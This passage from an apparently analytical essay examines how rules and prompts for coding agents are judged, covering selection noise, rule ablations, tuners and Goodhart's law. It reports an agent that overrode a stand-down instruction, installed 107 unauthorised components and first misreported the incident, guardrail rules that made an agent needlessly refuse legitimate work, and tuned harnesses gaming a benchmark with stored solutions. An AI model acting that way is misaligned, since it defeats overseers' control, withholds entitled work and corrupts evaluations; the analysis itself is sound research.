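| 20 | 18.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 500 | 29.6 points | 2.8 points |

The rule version an automatic tuner picks from 500 tries is actually 2 points better than the one an author picks from three, but its reported gain is 21 points higher.

### Random rules that did as well as expert ones

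The figures of 58 tasks and 13.8 points come from the largest controlled experiment on rule files discussed here. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 679 rule files with 25,532 rules from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on SWE-bench Verified. The main claims of the May 2026 version are that random rules help as much as expert ones, that adding up to 50 rules does no visible damage, and that prohibitions help while positive directives hurt.

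For the first three experiments, the researchers chose 58 tasks that the agent passed 30–70% of the time without rules. In their screening runs, rules made no difference on tasks that the agent always passed or always failed. Choosing these 58 tasks makes an effect easier to see, but luck also matters most on them, because a single run's outcome is least predictable when the chance of passing is near one half.

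The first experiment compared eight conditions with one run per task. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the rules had no effect.

| Condition | Pass rate | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | – | – | – |
| Random rules | 63.8% | 12 | 4 | .077 |
| Expert-curated rules | 63.8% | 14 | 6 | .115 |
| Popular rules | 60.3% | 18 | 12 | .361 |
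| Rules from the wrong domain | 58.6% | 15 | 10 | .424 |
| Rules from the right domain | 56.9% | 11 | 7 | .481 |
| Rules in shuffled order | 56.9% | 13 | 9 | .523 |
| Files without format conversion | 56.9% | 15 | 11 | .556 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to priming. In their account, the presence of orderly, relevant text makes the model work more carefully, and the content of the rules matters much less. As a sharper test, they suggest comparing full rule files with a single sentence such as "follow best practices".

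The researchers acknowledge that no single condition differs significantly from the no-rule score. They rely instead on all seven scoring higher, which would have a probability of only .008 if each comparison were an independent coin toss. But the comparisons aren't independent, because all seven use the same no-rule run. If that run was unlucky, every other condition will look good beside it. If rules made no difference, each of the eight conditions would be equally likely to score lowest, so the no-rule condition would come last one time in eight.

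The second experiment gives good reason to suspect that the first no-rule score came from an unlucky run. It used the same agent and 58 tasks but varied the number of rules from 0 to 50. With no rules, the agent scored 60.3%, which is 10.3 points higher than before. The new score averages three runs per task, the one difference in method that the researchers report. If the four no-rule runs were independent, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. Measured against 60.3%, the gain from expert rules and from random rules falls from 13.8 points to 3.5. The average of all seven rule conditions, 59.6%, is slightly below the new no-rule score.

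This also weakens the priming explanation. If the mere presence of rules helped, scores should jump between zero rules and the first few, but Zhang and colleagues report stable pass rates from 0 to 50 rules. The simplest reading is that none of these rule sets changed the pass rate much. The third experiment, which compared five types of rule, ten rules at a time, fits that reading. Scores ranged from 53.4% for architecture rules to 63.8% for rules on tools and process, with no significant differences.

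### Do prohibitions help and directives harm?

The claim about prohibitions comes from an ablation, meaning that the researchers removed one part at a time and measured the change. They wrote 18 rules, ran the agent on 35 tasks with all of them in force (it passed 65.7%), and then removed each rule in turn. They called a rule helpful if the pass rate fell by more than 5 points without it, and harmful if the rate rose by more than 5. Eleven rules were neither, and these are the other seven:

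| Rule | Estimated effect | Number of tasks | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | +20.0 points | 7 | .016 |
| Do not install new dependencies | +8.6 | 3 | .508 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | +5.7 | 2 | .688 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | −8.6 | 3 | .508 |
| Handle edge cases | −11.4 | 4 | .289 |
| Read existing test files | −14.3 | 5 | .180–.227 |
| Follow existing code style | −14.3 | 5 | .180–.227 |

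All three helpful rules are prohibitions and all four harmful ones are positive directives (p = .029), but the evidence for this split is weaker than it looks. One rule counts as helpful because of two tasks out of 35. The split disappears if the threshold for labeling a rule helpful or harmful is 10 points instead of 5, and a test that uses no threshold gives p ≈ .13. The result also depends on counting "preserve backward compatibility" as a positive directive. It could equally be read as a prohibition on breaking compatibility, which would raise p to .14.

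Only the rule against unrelated refactoring has an individually significant result. If the 18 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = .016 by luck would be up to 1 − 0.984¹⁸, or about 25%. They are not independent, because each compares its result with the same 18-rule run. Zhang and colleagues say the refactoring result would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. It is also doubtful because two similar rules, "make minimal, targeted changes" and "do not modify files unrelated to the issue", stayed in force when the researchers removed the refactoring rule. It would be odd for the third of three overlapping rules to add 20 points.

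If no rule had any effect, the 18 estimates would have a standard deviation of about 8.0 points, the standard error of a single run on 35 tasks at this pass rate. Their actual standard deviation is 8.3. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a spread of about 2 points for the true effects, though 18 rules are too few to measure it well. This is consistent with the 3 points assumed above, under which the shrinkage formula reduces the 20-point effect to 1.3 points.

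In another part of the study, the researchers applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent had solved without rules. Fourteen of the 18 rules "broke" at least two of these tasks, and the worst broke four. But when the researchers reran the 17 tasks without rules, the agent solved only 15 (88.2%). At that failure rate, noise alone would make about 11 of the 18 rules break two or more tasks, and two or three rules break four or more. The researchers suggest that stacking all 18 rules didn't compound the damage because the rules' separate biases partly cancel out, but if most of the individual harm was noise, there was little to cancel.

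Zhang and colleagues call the prohibition pattern suggestive and ask for replication with other agents, since they tested one model on one benchmark of Python bug fixes. They estimate that their tests could detect effects of about 15 points. Their advice to prefer prohibitions may well be right, but these data can't show it. The data also don't show that rules are useless, because the tests could not detect a 3-point effect in either direction, and a 3-point gain would still be worth having. A large effect from generic advice does look unlikely for this agent on these tasks.

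### When selection stops paying and when it does harm

Under the shrinkage formula, the top scorer's expected true gain is smaller than its measured gain, but selecting it is never counterproductive, because a higher measured gain always means a higher expected true gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this depends on the error being normally distributed. They write the measure as the goal plus an error and examine how measure and goal correlate among the very highest scores.

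If the error and the goal are both normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, which produces large values more often than a normal distribution does, the goal improves at first and then levels off. After that, higher scores come only from larger errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless. The *strong* law applies when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that huge errors are much more common than very good candidates. An extreme score then most likely results from an extreme error, and the correlation among the top scores turns negative.

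Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added the term *benign* for the case where the measure becomes uninformative at the top but the goal keeps rising. They also dropped the assumption that error and goal are independent. For normal variables, with a = Var(T), b = Var(e) and c = Cov(T, e), the fraction in the shrinkage formula becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

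When c = 0, this reduces to the formula above. If c is negative and larger in size than a, the fraction is negative, and the highest-scoring rules are worse than average. This can't happen when true effects vary more than the error does, but in the 58-task example the error varies far more.

The dependence matters because independent error can do only limited harm. If the error is independent of the goal, a better rule is more likely than a worse one to clear any given threshold, so the rules that pass are on average at least as good as the full set of candidates. Very strong selection can lose what milder selection gained, but the result can fall below the average before selection only if the error is large when the goal is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case with a heavy-tailed error, and the expected goal falls towards its minimum as selection gets stronger.

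A pass rate averages many separate successes and failures and stays between 0 and 100%, so its run-to-run error has no heavy tail. An author who picks rules by pass rate can usually expect the benign case. Heavy tails and negative dependence are more plausible when a candidate rule can raise the score without helping the agent do the task, for instance by containing the answers. Such a rule has a very large error and a true effect of zero or less.

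Noise can also do harm in a simpler way, by making a harmful rule look helpful. The formula assumes that true effects centre on zero. If the average rule instead has an effect of μ points, the expected true gain is μ + k(D − μ), where k is the fraction from the formula, about 0.095 in the 58-task example. If the average rule lowered performance by 2 points, say by distracting the agent, a rule with a measured gain of 13.8 points would have an expected true loss of about half a point. Nobody knows the average effect precisely, but Gloaguen and colleagues, whose work Aliabadi summarises, found that context files raised token costs by more than 20% without consistently helping agents solve more tasks.

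### What automatic tuners keep on fresh tasks

An automatic prompt tuner follows the same procedure as the author, but faster. Typically, a language model reads the agent's failures and rewrites the prompt, and the program keeps the versions that score best on a validation set (the examples used to choose between versions). Studies from 2026 compare the winning prompt's validation score with its score on fresh tasks, which shows how much of the gain came from luck or a close fit to the validation examples.

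It seems common for tuned prompts to lose a moderate part of their measured gain on new examples. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examines 17 tuned prompts that gained an average of 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 on test examples, keeping about 66% of the gain. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where gains were small, nearly all of the gain remained (2.9 points in validation and 2.6 on test examples). On the other benchmarks, it fell from 15.0 points to 8.9. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a tuner that chose among prompts using only 24 tasks. On 500 new tasks that shared no topics with them, the chosen prompt raised the average reward from the original prompt's 0.702 to 0.781. This gain was smaller than in validation, which the paper attributes to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge, an example of the regressional mode.

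Twenty-four tasks are too few to rank similar candidates. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts both scored 16 out of 24 but differed by 8.34 points on 120 new examples. Some apparent lessons from tuning rest on equally weak evidence. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reports that a simpler prompt the tuner had never validated scored 52.0% on 150 test questions, while the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3%. The paper takes this as a sign that the agent's understanding was a better guide than the scores, but the two results differ by only four questions.

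Sometimes the whole gain disappears on fresh questions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares eight tuning runs. In one, a tuner called SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its selection set for a question-answering task but lost 3.2 on fresh questions. The gains from two runs of another tuner, GEPA, on mathematics problems did carry over. Starting from a prompt already tuned by hand, GEPA ran for about ten hours and returned the prompt unchanged.

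Larger reversals need another explanation. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA tuned prompts on 30 examples, and the tuned prompts scored 34.0% on new examples, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. Independent noise can erase a gain, but it doesn't make the selected prompt 28 points worse than the original, so the tuning must have changed the prompt in ways that hurt performance outside the 30 examples.

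The problem extends to tuners that rewrite an agent's tools and control code along with its prompt. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested one such tuner on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Even when the tuner could see results from the same tests used for the final score, the agent's average score rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The unchanged agent scored 82.0% when it tried each task five times and the tests were used to pick a successful attempt. They conclude that the reported benefits of such tuning come largely from repeated attempts. They also found that tuning did help in long games with detailed feedback, including an 80% improvement over the comparison method on ARC-AGI-3.

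Fresh tasks don't expose every kind of overfitting. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes an average of 89% of such tuners' gains to overfitting. Some tuned systems contained ready-made solution recipes for the way the benchmark generates its questions, and the most extreme ones no longer called the language model. The recipes also worked on the held-out questions, which the same process had generated. Large, non-random errors like this can make strong selection harmful, and repeating the test would only reproduce the misleading score.

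### Repeats, fresh tasks and a new no-rule run

For a rule that follows an incident, the first step is to run the failed task several times without the rule. If it fails three times in ten, the rule's author knows roughly how many successful runs in a row with the rule would suggest that it helps. If it never fails again, there is not yet a measured failure rate for the rule to reduce. When a single failure would be very harmful, such as deleting a database, waiting for statistics makes no sense, but a hook that blocks the command is better than an untested rule.

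For a comparison on trial tasks, the number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, and follow approximately from

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

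where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and δ the improvement. Their median σ was 1.5 points. With 58 tasks near a 50% pass rate, σ is about 6.6, and detecting even 5 points takes about 28 runs of each version. Most maintainers can't afford that for every line in a file. They can test the few rules that matter most, or test the file as a whole.

Repeating the trials reduces only run-to-run error. It will not reveal whether a rule suits those particular tasks by chance. Choosing the winning rule on one set of tasks and measuring its gain on another gives an unbiased estimate of the gain on similar tasks, as long as nobody uses the second score to choose again. *TextReg* (2026) points out that a tuned prompt can do well on fresh samples from the same source and still get worse on harder or related tasks, so the measured gain may not carry over to a different kind of work.

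Each comparison should include new runs of the no-rule version, as many as for the version with the rule. If an old baseline is reused, its chance error affects every later comparison, as probably happened with the 50.0% in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment. An old baseline also becomes outdated when the model or the project changes.

If the rules in a file were kept because of lucky trial results, their combined benefit will be smaller than the sum of their measured gains. Under the assumptions of the 58-task example, ten rules that each showed a 5-point gain would together raise the score by about 5 points instead of 50, even if none of them interfered with another. Adding more rules in the same way will keep producing apparent gains on the trial tasks but hardly change the score on fresh tasks. Removing one of the lucky rules should also hardly change that score. If removing a rule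 clearly improves the score on some kind of task, the rule was lowering performance there, which noise does not explain.

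## Checking whether a rule is applied beyond the cases it fits: the extremal mode

An author sees a rule work in a limited range of cases, covering a few kinds of task, one or two models, and a certain amount of the behaviour the rule asks for. In the extremal mode, the agent applies the rule outside that range, where following it no longer goes along with good work. Noise makes a benefit look bigger than it is, but an overextended rule can do real harm that will recur whenever someone repeats the test.

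An agent can go beyond the cases a rule fits in two ways. The intensity can differ, when the agent does far more of the behaviour than the author ever saw, such as checking its work twelve times instead of twice. The setting can also differ, when the rule is used for tasks or models unlike those the author had in mind. A difference in intensity is usually what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, since the author knows the behaviour's effects only at lower levels. A new setting is more often a change in regime. Both can happen at once, because a new model may respond to the same words with much more of the behaviour.

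### When more checking stops helping

Suppose that k checks of a piece of work are worth

10k − k²

in some unit that weighs the errors caught against the time spent and the damage from needless corrections. The author has watched an agent make one, two or three checks. More checking helped each time, so the author writes "always double-check your work".

| Checks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
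| Value | 9 | 16 | 21 | 25 | 16 | 0 | −24 |

The net gain is highest at five checks, and each further check reduces it. Twelve checks produce a net loss of 24, whereas a straight line fitted to the three cases the author saw would predict a gain of about 75.

The author could in principle have noticed the bend, because the second check added 7 points and the third only 5. But real trials have measurement error. If each measured value has a standard error of s, the 12-point gain from one check to three is more than twice its own standard error when s is below about 4.2. The 2-point drop between successive gains meets the same standard only when s is below about 0.4, which takes roughly a hundred times as many runs. Trials that easily show that a rule helps will therefore rarely show where it stops helping. Testing the agent with twelve checks takes much less work.

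A checking rule without a stopping condition leaves the number of checks to the agent. An agent told to "always double-check your work" complies whether it checks five times or twelve. "Keep checking until you find nothing to fix" has a stopping condition, but the number of checks then depends on how readily the agent finds something. If each check turns up a problem, real or imagined, with probability q, the agent makes 1/(1 − q) checks on average. That is three checks when q is 2/3 and twelve when q is 11/12.

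### Guidance that outlives its model

In Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (August 2026), product manager Wendy Breiding writes that instruction files grow because people add a rule for each mistake and a workaround for each changed tool, then keep them all when a new model arrives. Old files may contain instructions to read every file before making a change, or never to stop until the solution is perfect. Breiding calls such lines prompt folklore and warns that rigid procedures can cause needless exploration. The instruction about perfection also clearly lacks a usable stopping condition.

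Some of the lines Breiding wants to remove are out of date. If a file still warns about a broken script that someone has since fixed, agents will keep avoiding a problem that no longer exists. "Read every file" is different because it may well have helped a model that read too little. Breiding doesn't mention Goodhart's law, so calling such a failure extremal is an interpretation, as it is in the other cases below.

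Claude Code's system prompt is a more detailed example. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar recalls that the prompt used to tell the model to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some requests, since some users want documentation and very complex code can need a longer explanation. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because older models often wrote incorrect comments. Shihipar says newer models can judge for themselves when a comment is useful. This looks like a change in regime, because writing fewer comments reduced errors only while many comments were wrong.

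For Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The models didn't need the deleted text to reach the same score, but this doesn't show that the text was harmful, because deleting a useless rule also leaves the score unchanged. If the old rules had been doing much damage on those tasks, the score should have risen. Shihipar also doesn't give the smallest loss that the evaluations could have detected.

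### Emphasis that newer models take too seriously

Authors often write an instruction in capitals because an earlier model didn't follow a milder version. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than their predecessors, so wording meant to make a model use a tool more often may now make it use the tool too often. Anthropic suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". It also warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes overuse, and recommends telling the model to use the tool when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem.

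The advice on verification is closer to the toy example. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model verifies its own work without being told to, and instructions to double-check add to what it already does. Anthropic reports that removing them reduces wasted tokens with no loss in quality. On the toy curve, suppose the rule makes an agent add three checks to the m checks it would have made anyway. The rule is then worth

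[10(m + 3) − (m + 3)²] − [10m − m²] = 21 − 6m.

The rule gains 21 with a model that makes no checks of its own but loses 9 with a model that already makes five. Its wording and the number of checks it adds are the same in both cases.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra may test more broadly than small coding tasks require. Astra can also be more sensitive than earlier models to AGENTS.md and to skills (files of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work), so OpenAI strongly recommends auditing both. Provencher's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* adds that old reminders to run tests can cause unnecessary testing, and that requiring an agent to read a stack of documents before every edit is excessive for a typo. If users wrote strong "ask first" rules after an earlier model acted without permission, Astra may stop where they would have been happy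 for it to continue.

A restriction can also exclude too much. If a code-review prompt asks for high-severity issues only, Opus 5 may follow it literally and report fewer issues. The same restriction may have been harmless with a model that followed it loosely. Anthropic recommends asking for every issue and filtering the list afterwards.

Whether a newer model needs fewer instructions to check its work seems to depend on the model and the task. Anthropic still recommends self-checks in general, saying they reliably catch errors, especially in coding and mathematics, but it names Opus 5 as the exception. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower output quality. Yet it also recommends explicit verification at regular intervals during long runs, using separate subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), while the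 Opus 5 guide recommends against using subagents to verify. The length of the work may explain some of the difference, since a run of several hours probably benefits from more checks than a short edit.

These guides are useful but limited evidence. The developers have seen their models used far more than anyone else has, but they publish few figures to support their advice, and a company has an interest in presenting its new model as needing less help. Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment independently supports the general point that models differ in how strongly they respond to a rule, but it can't show whether stronger responses do harm.

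### A general directive against a specific refusal

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident in a university lab where an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled daily operations. Its guidelines required it to be resourceful before asking for help, and also to ask first about anything uncertain. No guideline set a priority between these two requirements or covered software installation. The agent recommended installing a tool, a second agent objected, and the head of the lab agreed to wait. The first agent then acknowledged an explicit instruction to stand down.

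Six hours after first raising the tool, the lab head forwarded a discussion of it but didn't ask for it to be installed. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a problem, took an ambiguous "continue" as approval and started installing it. When a step failed, the agent tried a method that was more forceful or needed broader permissions. The lab head stopped it after about twelve minutes. By then the agent had installed 107 unauthorised components and overwritten the list of its existing skills.

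Cuadros and Maiga call this a directive weighting error, in which a general instruction to be resourceful outweighed a specific instruction not to act. The error also fits both routes of the extremal mode. Resourcefulness usually helps when the obstacle is technical, such as a missing file, but here the main obstacle was somebody's decision. The directive also set no limit on failed attempts or added privilege beyond which the agent should go back to a person.

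This case shows that an agent can acknowledge a specific prohibition and act against it within hours, but not how often that happens, whether other models would do the same, or what caused it. Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge that the agent already favoured the tool, that it had unrestricted access to the command line, and that models are generally imperfect at resolving conflicting instructions. The lab had run the agent with equivalent access for about two weeks without a comparable incident on record, so the guidelines and access were not enough on their own to cause this one. The agent's explanations don't establish the cause either, because it first reported the event as a technical failure and described it as a policy violation only when someone questioned it in a structured way.

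The conflict between the two guidelines might therefore explain the behaviour without Goodhart's law. To help decide, someone could run an ablation that recreates the situation many times, with and without the line about resourcefulness, while keeping the access, the forwarded text and the refusal the same. If the agent installed the tool equally often without the line, the line wasn't the cause. Cuadros and Maiga instead propose varying the forwarded text, which would test whether it triggered the behaviour. Their main practical recommendation holds either way. They advise that software should enforce any refusal that matters, because an agent can ignore a message.

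### Conditions, exceptions and stopping points

The obvious remedy is to write the rule's range into the rule. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, do this with five fields. Slightly reworded, their example is:

```
When:     A bug needs a fix in the source code, and a test reveals it.
DoNot:    Edit the test so that it passes.
Unless:   The task asks for a correction to the test.
Instead:  Repair the code, then run the test again.
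ApplyAt:  Changing the project and validating the change.
```

"When" and "ApplyAt" limit the setting, "Unless" lists the exceptions, and "Instead" gives the agent a way to continue. The format has no field for a stopping point, but some rules contain one. For example, after a failed command, the agent should diagnose the error, make one limited correction, and retry.

Dai and Wang derived 15 such rules from 461 recorded failures by coding agents. The agent uses a short routing file to decide which rules to load for each task. Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 other tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without.

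| Share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Provoking step handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules raised overall success on these tasks by 13.3 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 21.7). But the needless refusals, which never occurred without the rules, suggest that the agent applied them too widely. In a typical failure, it blocked the bad step and then gave up on work it could safely have continued. The fall in completed legitimate work is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from a 17-point loss to a 3-point gain, so a substantial loss remains possible.

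Every test task also contained a provoking step. Such steps are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so the rules would have less to prevent there. The experiment doesn't show how often the agent would refuse harmless ordinary work. All the tasks used one repository, and the human reviewers could tell which runs had the rules.

Dai and Wang didn't test the same prohibitions without their conditions, which is the study's biggest gap on the question of range. The results show that conditional rules can work, but not how much the conditions contribute, because the improvement may have come from the prohibitions, the suggested alternatives or the routing. Additional runs with only the "DoNot" lines would have shown whether the conditions reduced needless refusals.

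For intensity, OpenAI's sample testing rule for GPT-6 is a better model. It tells the agent to run tests that suit the change and complete the required checks, and then to repeat or broaden the testing only if new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it. For an earlier model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI also recommended being explicit about acceptance criteria and about when the agent should continue or ask for help. Applied to the sample AGENTS.md file, a rule about testing could read:

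```
- After a change that affects behaviour, run the tests for the affected code.
- Fix failures that the change caused. Report any others and leave them.
- Once those tests pass, stop testing unless you edit the code again.
```

A stopping point doesn't need to be exactly right to be useful. In the toy example, the author has seen at most three checks and doesn't know that five would be best. A limit of three gives up 4 units of value compared with five but avoids the loss of 24.

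### The cost of conditions

Conditions make the guidance longer, and Anthropic warns that longer files reduce adherence. Loading rules selectively limits this problem. In Dai and Wang's test, the average cost of a run rose by only 2.5%. When a rule concerns only certain folders, Microsoft recommends putting it in a file that applies only to those folders, so that a rule about tests for React (a library for building web interfaces) doesn't load during a database migration. A folder restriction also prevents the model from misjudging whether the condition holds, because software applies it.

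Conditional wording may also weaken a rule where it should apply, as the lower compliance with Tsuchida and colleagues' "if" version suggests. Anyone who adds a condition to stop overuse should therefore check that the agent still follows the rule in the cases it was written for.

The more basic objection to adding conditions is that each one is another proxy and creates a new boundary where the rule can fail. "Skip the tests for changes under ten lines" is easy to check, but a one-line change to a login system needs testing more than a long change to the documentation. "Skip the tests for low-risk changes" is closer to what the author wants, but the agent has to judge the risk. An exception for login code would fix the case the author thought of, but it wouldn't cover code that handles payments or deletions.

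One way to avoid a growing list of exceptions is to let the rule vary with its context. Anthropic replaced its restriction on comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code, including how densely it is commented. The new rule allows long comments in a project that uses them, but it still fails in a badly written project, where the agent will copy bad habits. Another option is to state the result and leave the method open. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommended giving the expected outcome and success criteria, and removing step-by-step guidance unless the product requires a particular path.

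The objection is a good reason not to add conditions for every imaginable case. It is weaker against a condition that covers an observed failure, or one that sets a stopping point for a behaviour the agent can repeat indefinitely. In both situations, the current wording already applies to cases it doesn't fit, and the agent has reached one or probably will.

### Testing for a peak

If a rule suffers from the extremal mode through intensity, its benefit should rise and then fall as the agent does more of what the rule asks. A maintainer can test this by running the same tasks with different limits on the number of checks, for example zero, two, five and twelve. The maintainer should score the work with tests the agent never sees, and record time and token use separately. If quality levels off while time and token use keep rising, the extra checks are wasteful but don't damage the work. If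 quality falls, the agent has passed the point of greatest benefit. Reading session logs takes less work and can give an early warning. If the rule's author saw two or three checks per task and the agent now runs twelve, it has left the range where the rule is known to help.

To check the effect of setting, the maintainer can sort the tasks into kinds and compare results with and without the rule for each kind. An average over all tasks can hide harm to one kind. For example, a rule that gains 5 points on nine tasks out of ten and loses 45 on the tenth has an average effect of zero. The maintainer should choose the kinds before seeing the results, because with enough kinds, the rule will look harmful in at least one by chance.

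The extremal mode also predicts that a helpful rule can become harmful when the model improves. Suppose a rule requires a check after every edit in a task with twelve edits. On the toy curve, a model that complies a quarter of the time makes three checks and gains 21, while a more obedient model makes all twelve and loses 24. A stronger model may already make five checks without the rule, and any further checks would then lower the value. The developers' guides are consistent with this prediction, but they don't include results at several intensities, which would show the peak. A maintainer can look for the reversal by rerunning the trial on both the old and new models, with and without the rule.

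## Checking whether the prescribed behaviour produces the result: the causal mode

A rule can fail even on ordinary tasks, followed to an ordinary degree, if the behaviour it prescribes didn't cause the good results that accompanied it. Suppose an author sees in session logs that the agent wrote tests in most successful runs and in few failed ones, and adds "Write a test for every change" to the agent's rules. Whether the agent solves more tasks by following this rule depends on why tests and success went together. If easy tasks led to both, the rule increases the proxy, test writing, without making the tasks any easier. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal mode.

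Some rule authors require tests because they want the tests themselves, which colleagues will rely on when the code next changes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that developers will have to maintain the tests that agents write. For these rule authors, the required tests are nearly the result they want, so the causal mode hardly arises. It matters to those who require tests because they expect the agent's code to be correct more often.

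### Easy tasks, hard tasks and tests

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. It solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, whether or not it writes a test. It writes tests in 80% of easy runs, where it quickly sees what to test, and in 20% of hard runs. In 200 runs the author would see this:

| Tasks | Runs with a test | Solved | Runs without a test | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
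| Easy | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Hard | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 100 | 42 |

Runs with tests succeed 78% of the time and runs without them 42%, for an overall rate of 60%. Requiring tests everywhere will leave the overall rate at 60%, not bring it close to 78% as the author may hope, because writing a test doesn't change the success rate on either kind of task.

Write S for success, T for writing a test and d for the difficulty of the task. The logs show

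P(S | T) = Σ P(S | T, d) · P(d | T) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78,

while the rule produces

P(S | do(T)) = Σ P(S | T, d) · P(d) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60,

where do(T) means that somebody makes the agent write a test. Only the weights differ. Easy tasks make up 80% of the runs in which the agent chose to write a test, but only half of all the runs to which the rule applies.

Logs like these also make a real benefit look larger than it is. If a test added 5 points on both kinds of task, runs with tests would succeed 83% of the time and runs without them still 42%, a gap of 41 points. The rule would raise overall success by only 2.5 points, from 62.5% to 65%. The gain is so much smaller than the gap partly because half the runs already included a test.

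An author who sorts the runs by difficulty will see the gap disappear (90% against 90%, and 30% against 30%). Sorting works only for causes the author can observe. If understanding the bug leads the agent both to write tests and to solve the task, two runs of the same task can still differ in whether the agent understood the bug.

### The same problem in real logs

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found a real case of this in 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Earlier work had reported that longer runs fail more often, and someone writing guidance might turn that into a rule such as "finish within 30 steps". But hard tasks cause both long runs and failures. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, the longer runs tended to be the successful ones.

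Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents succeed more often if they gather context before editing and do more validation. This may not justify a rule, because comparing different agents on one task brings in another common cause, the model. They acknowledge this limitation, and their analysis suggests that the model is the main driver of both behaviour and outcome. A strong model may validate its work and also solve more tasks, so telling a weak model to validate may not help it solve more.

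Comparing success rates with and without a behaviour can mislead, as test writing shows. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counted new test files in 3,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. Across models, writing tests had little to do with success. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%. Yet the paper's counts imply that a single model, DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, solved 62.7% of the tasks on which it wrote a test file (277 of 442) and 39.7% of the others (23 of 58).

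### Telling agents to write tests, or not to

Chen and colleagues then had four models attempt all 500 tasks again with changed instructions. They told two that seldom or only sometimes wrote test files to write at least one per task, and two that usually wrote them to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as asked | Tasks solved, before and after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Output tokens |
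|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 359, 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −14.0% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. All the changes in output tokens are, except Gemini's.

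If test files had caused the 23-point gap in DeepSeek's logs, removing them from about 74% of tasks (the net change) should have lowered its success rate by about 17 points. The rate fell by 1.8 points. Dividing 1.8 by 0.74 gives an estimated benefit of about 2.4 points from having a test file, with an interval from a 3-point loss to an 8-point gain. This estimate assumes that the new instructions affected success only by removing test files. That is not quite right, because they also removed a reminder to test edge cases and banned new scripts.

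Comparing results over all 500 tasks avoids selecting tasks by how the first run went. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek obeyed and stopped writing test files, 49 went from solved to unsolved and 28 from unsolved to solved, a net loss of 21. But these were all tasks where the first run had included a test file, and those runs had gone better than average, so part of the loss was to be expected on a second attempt. On the other 127 tasks, the model solved 12 more than it had in the first run.

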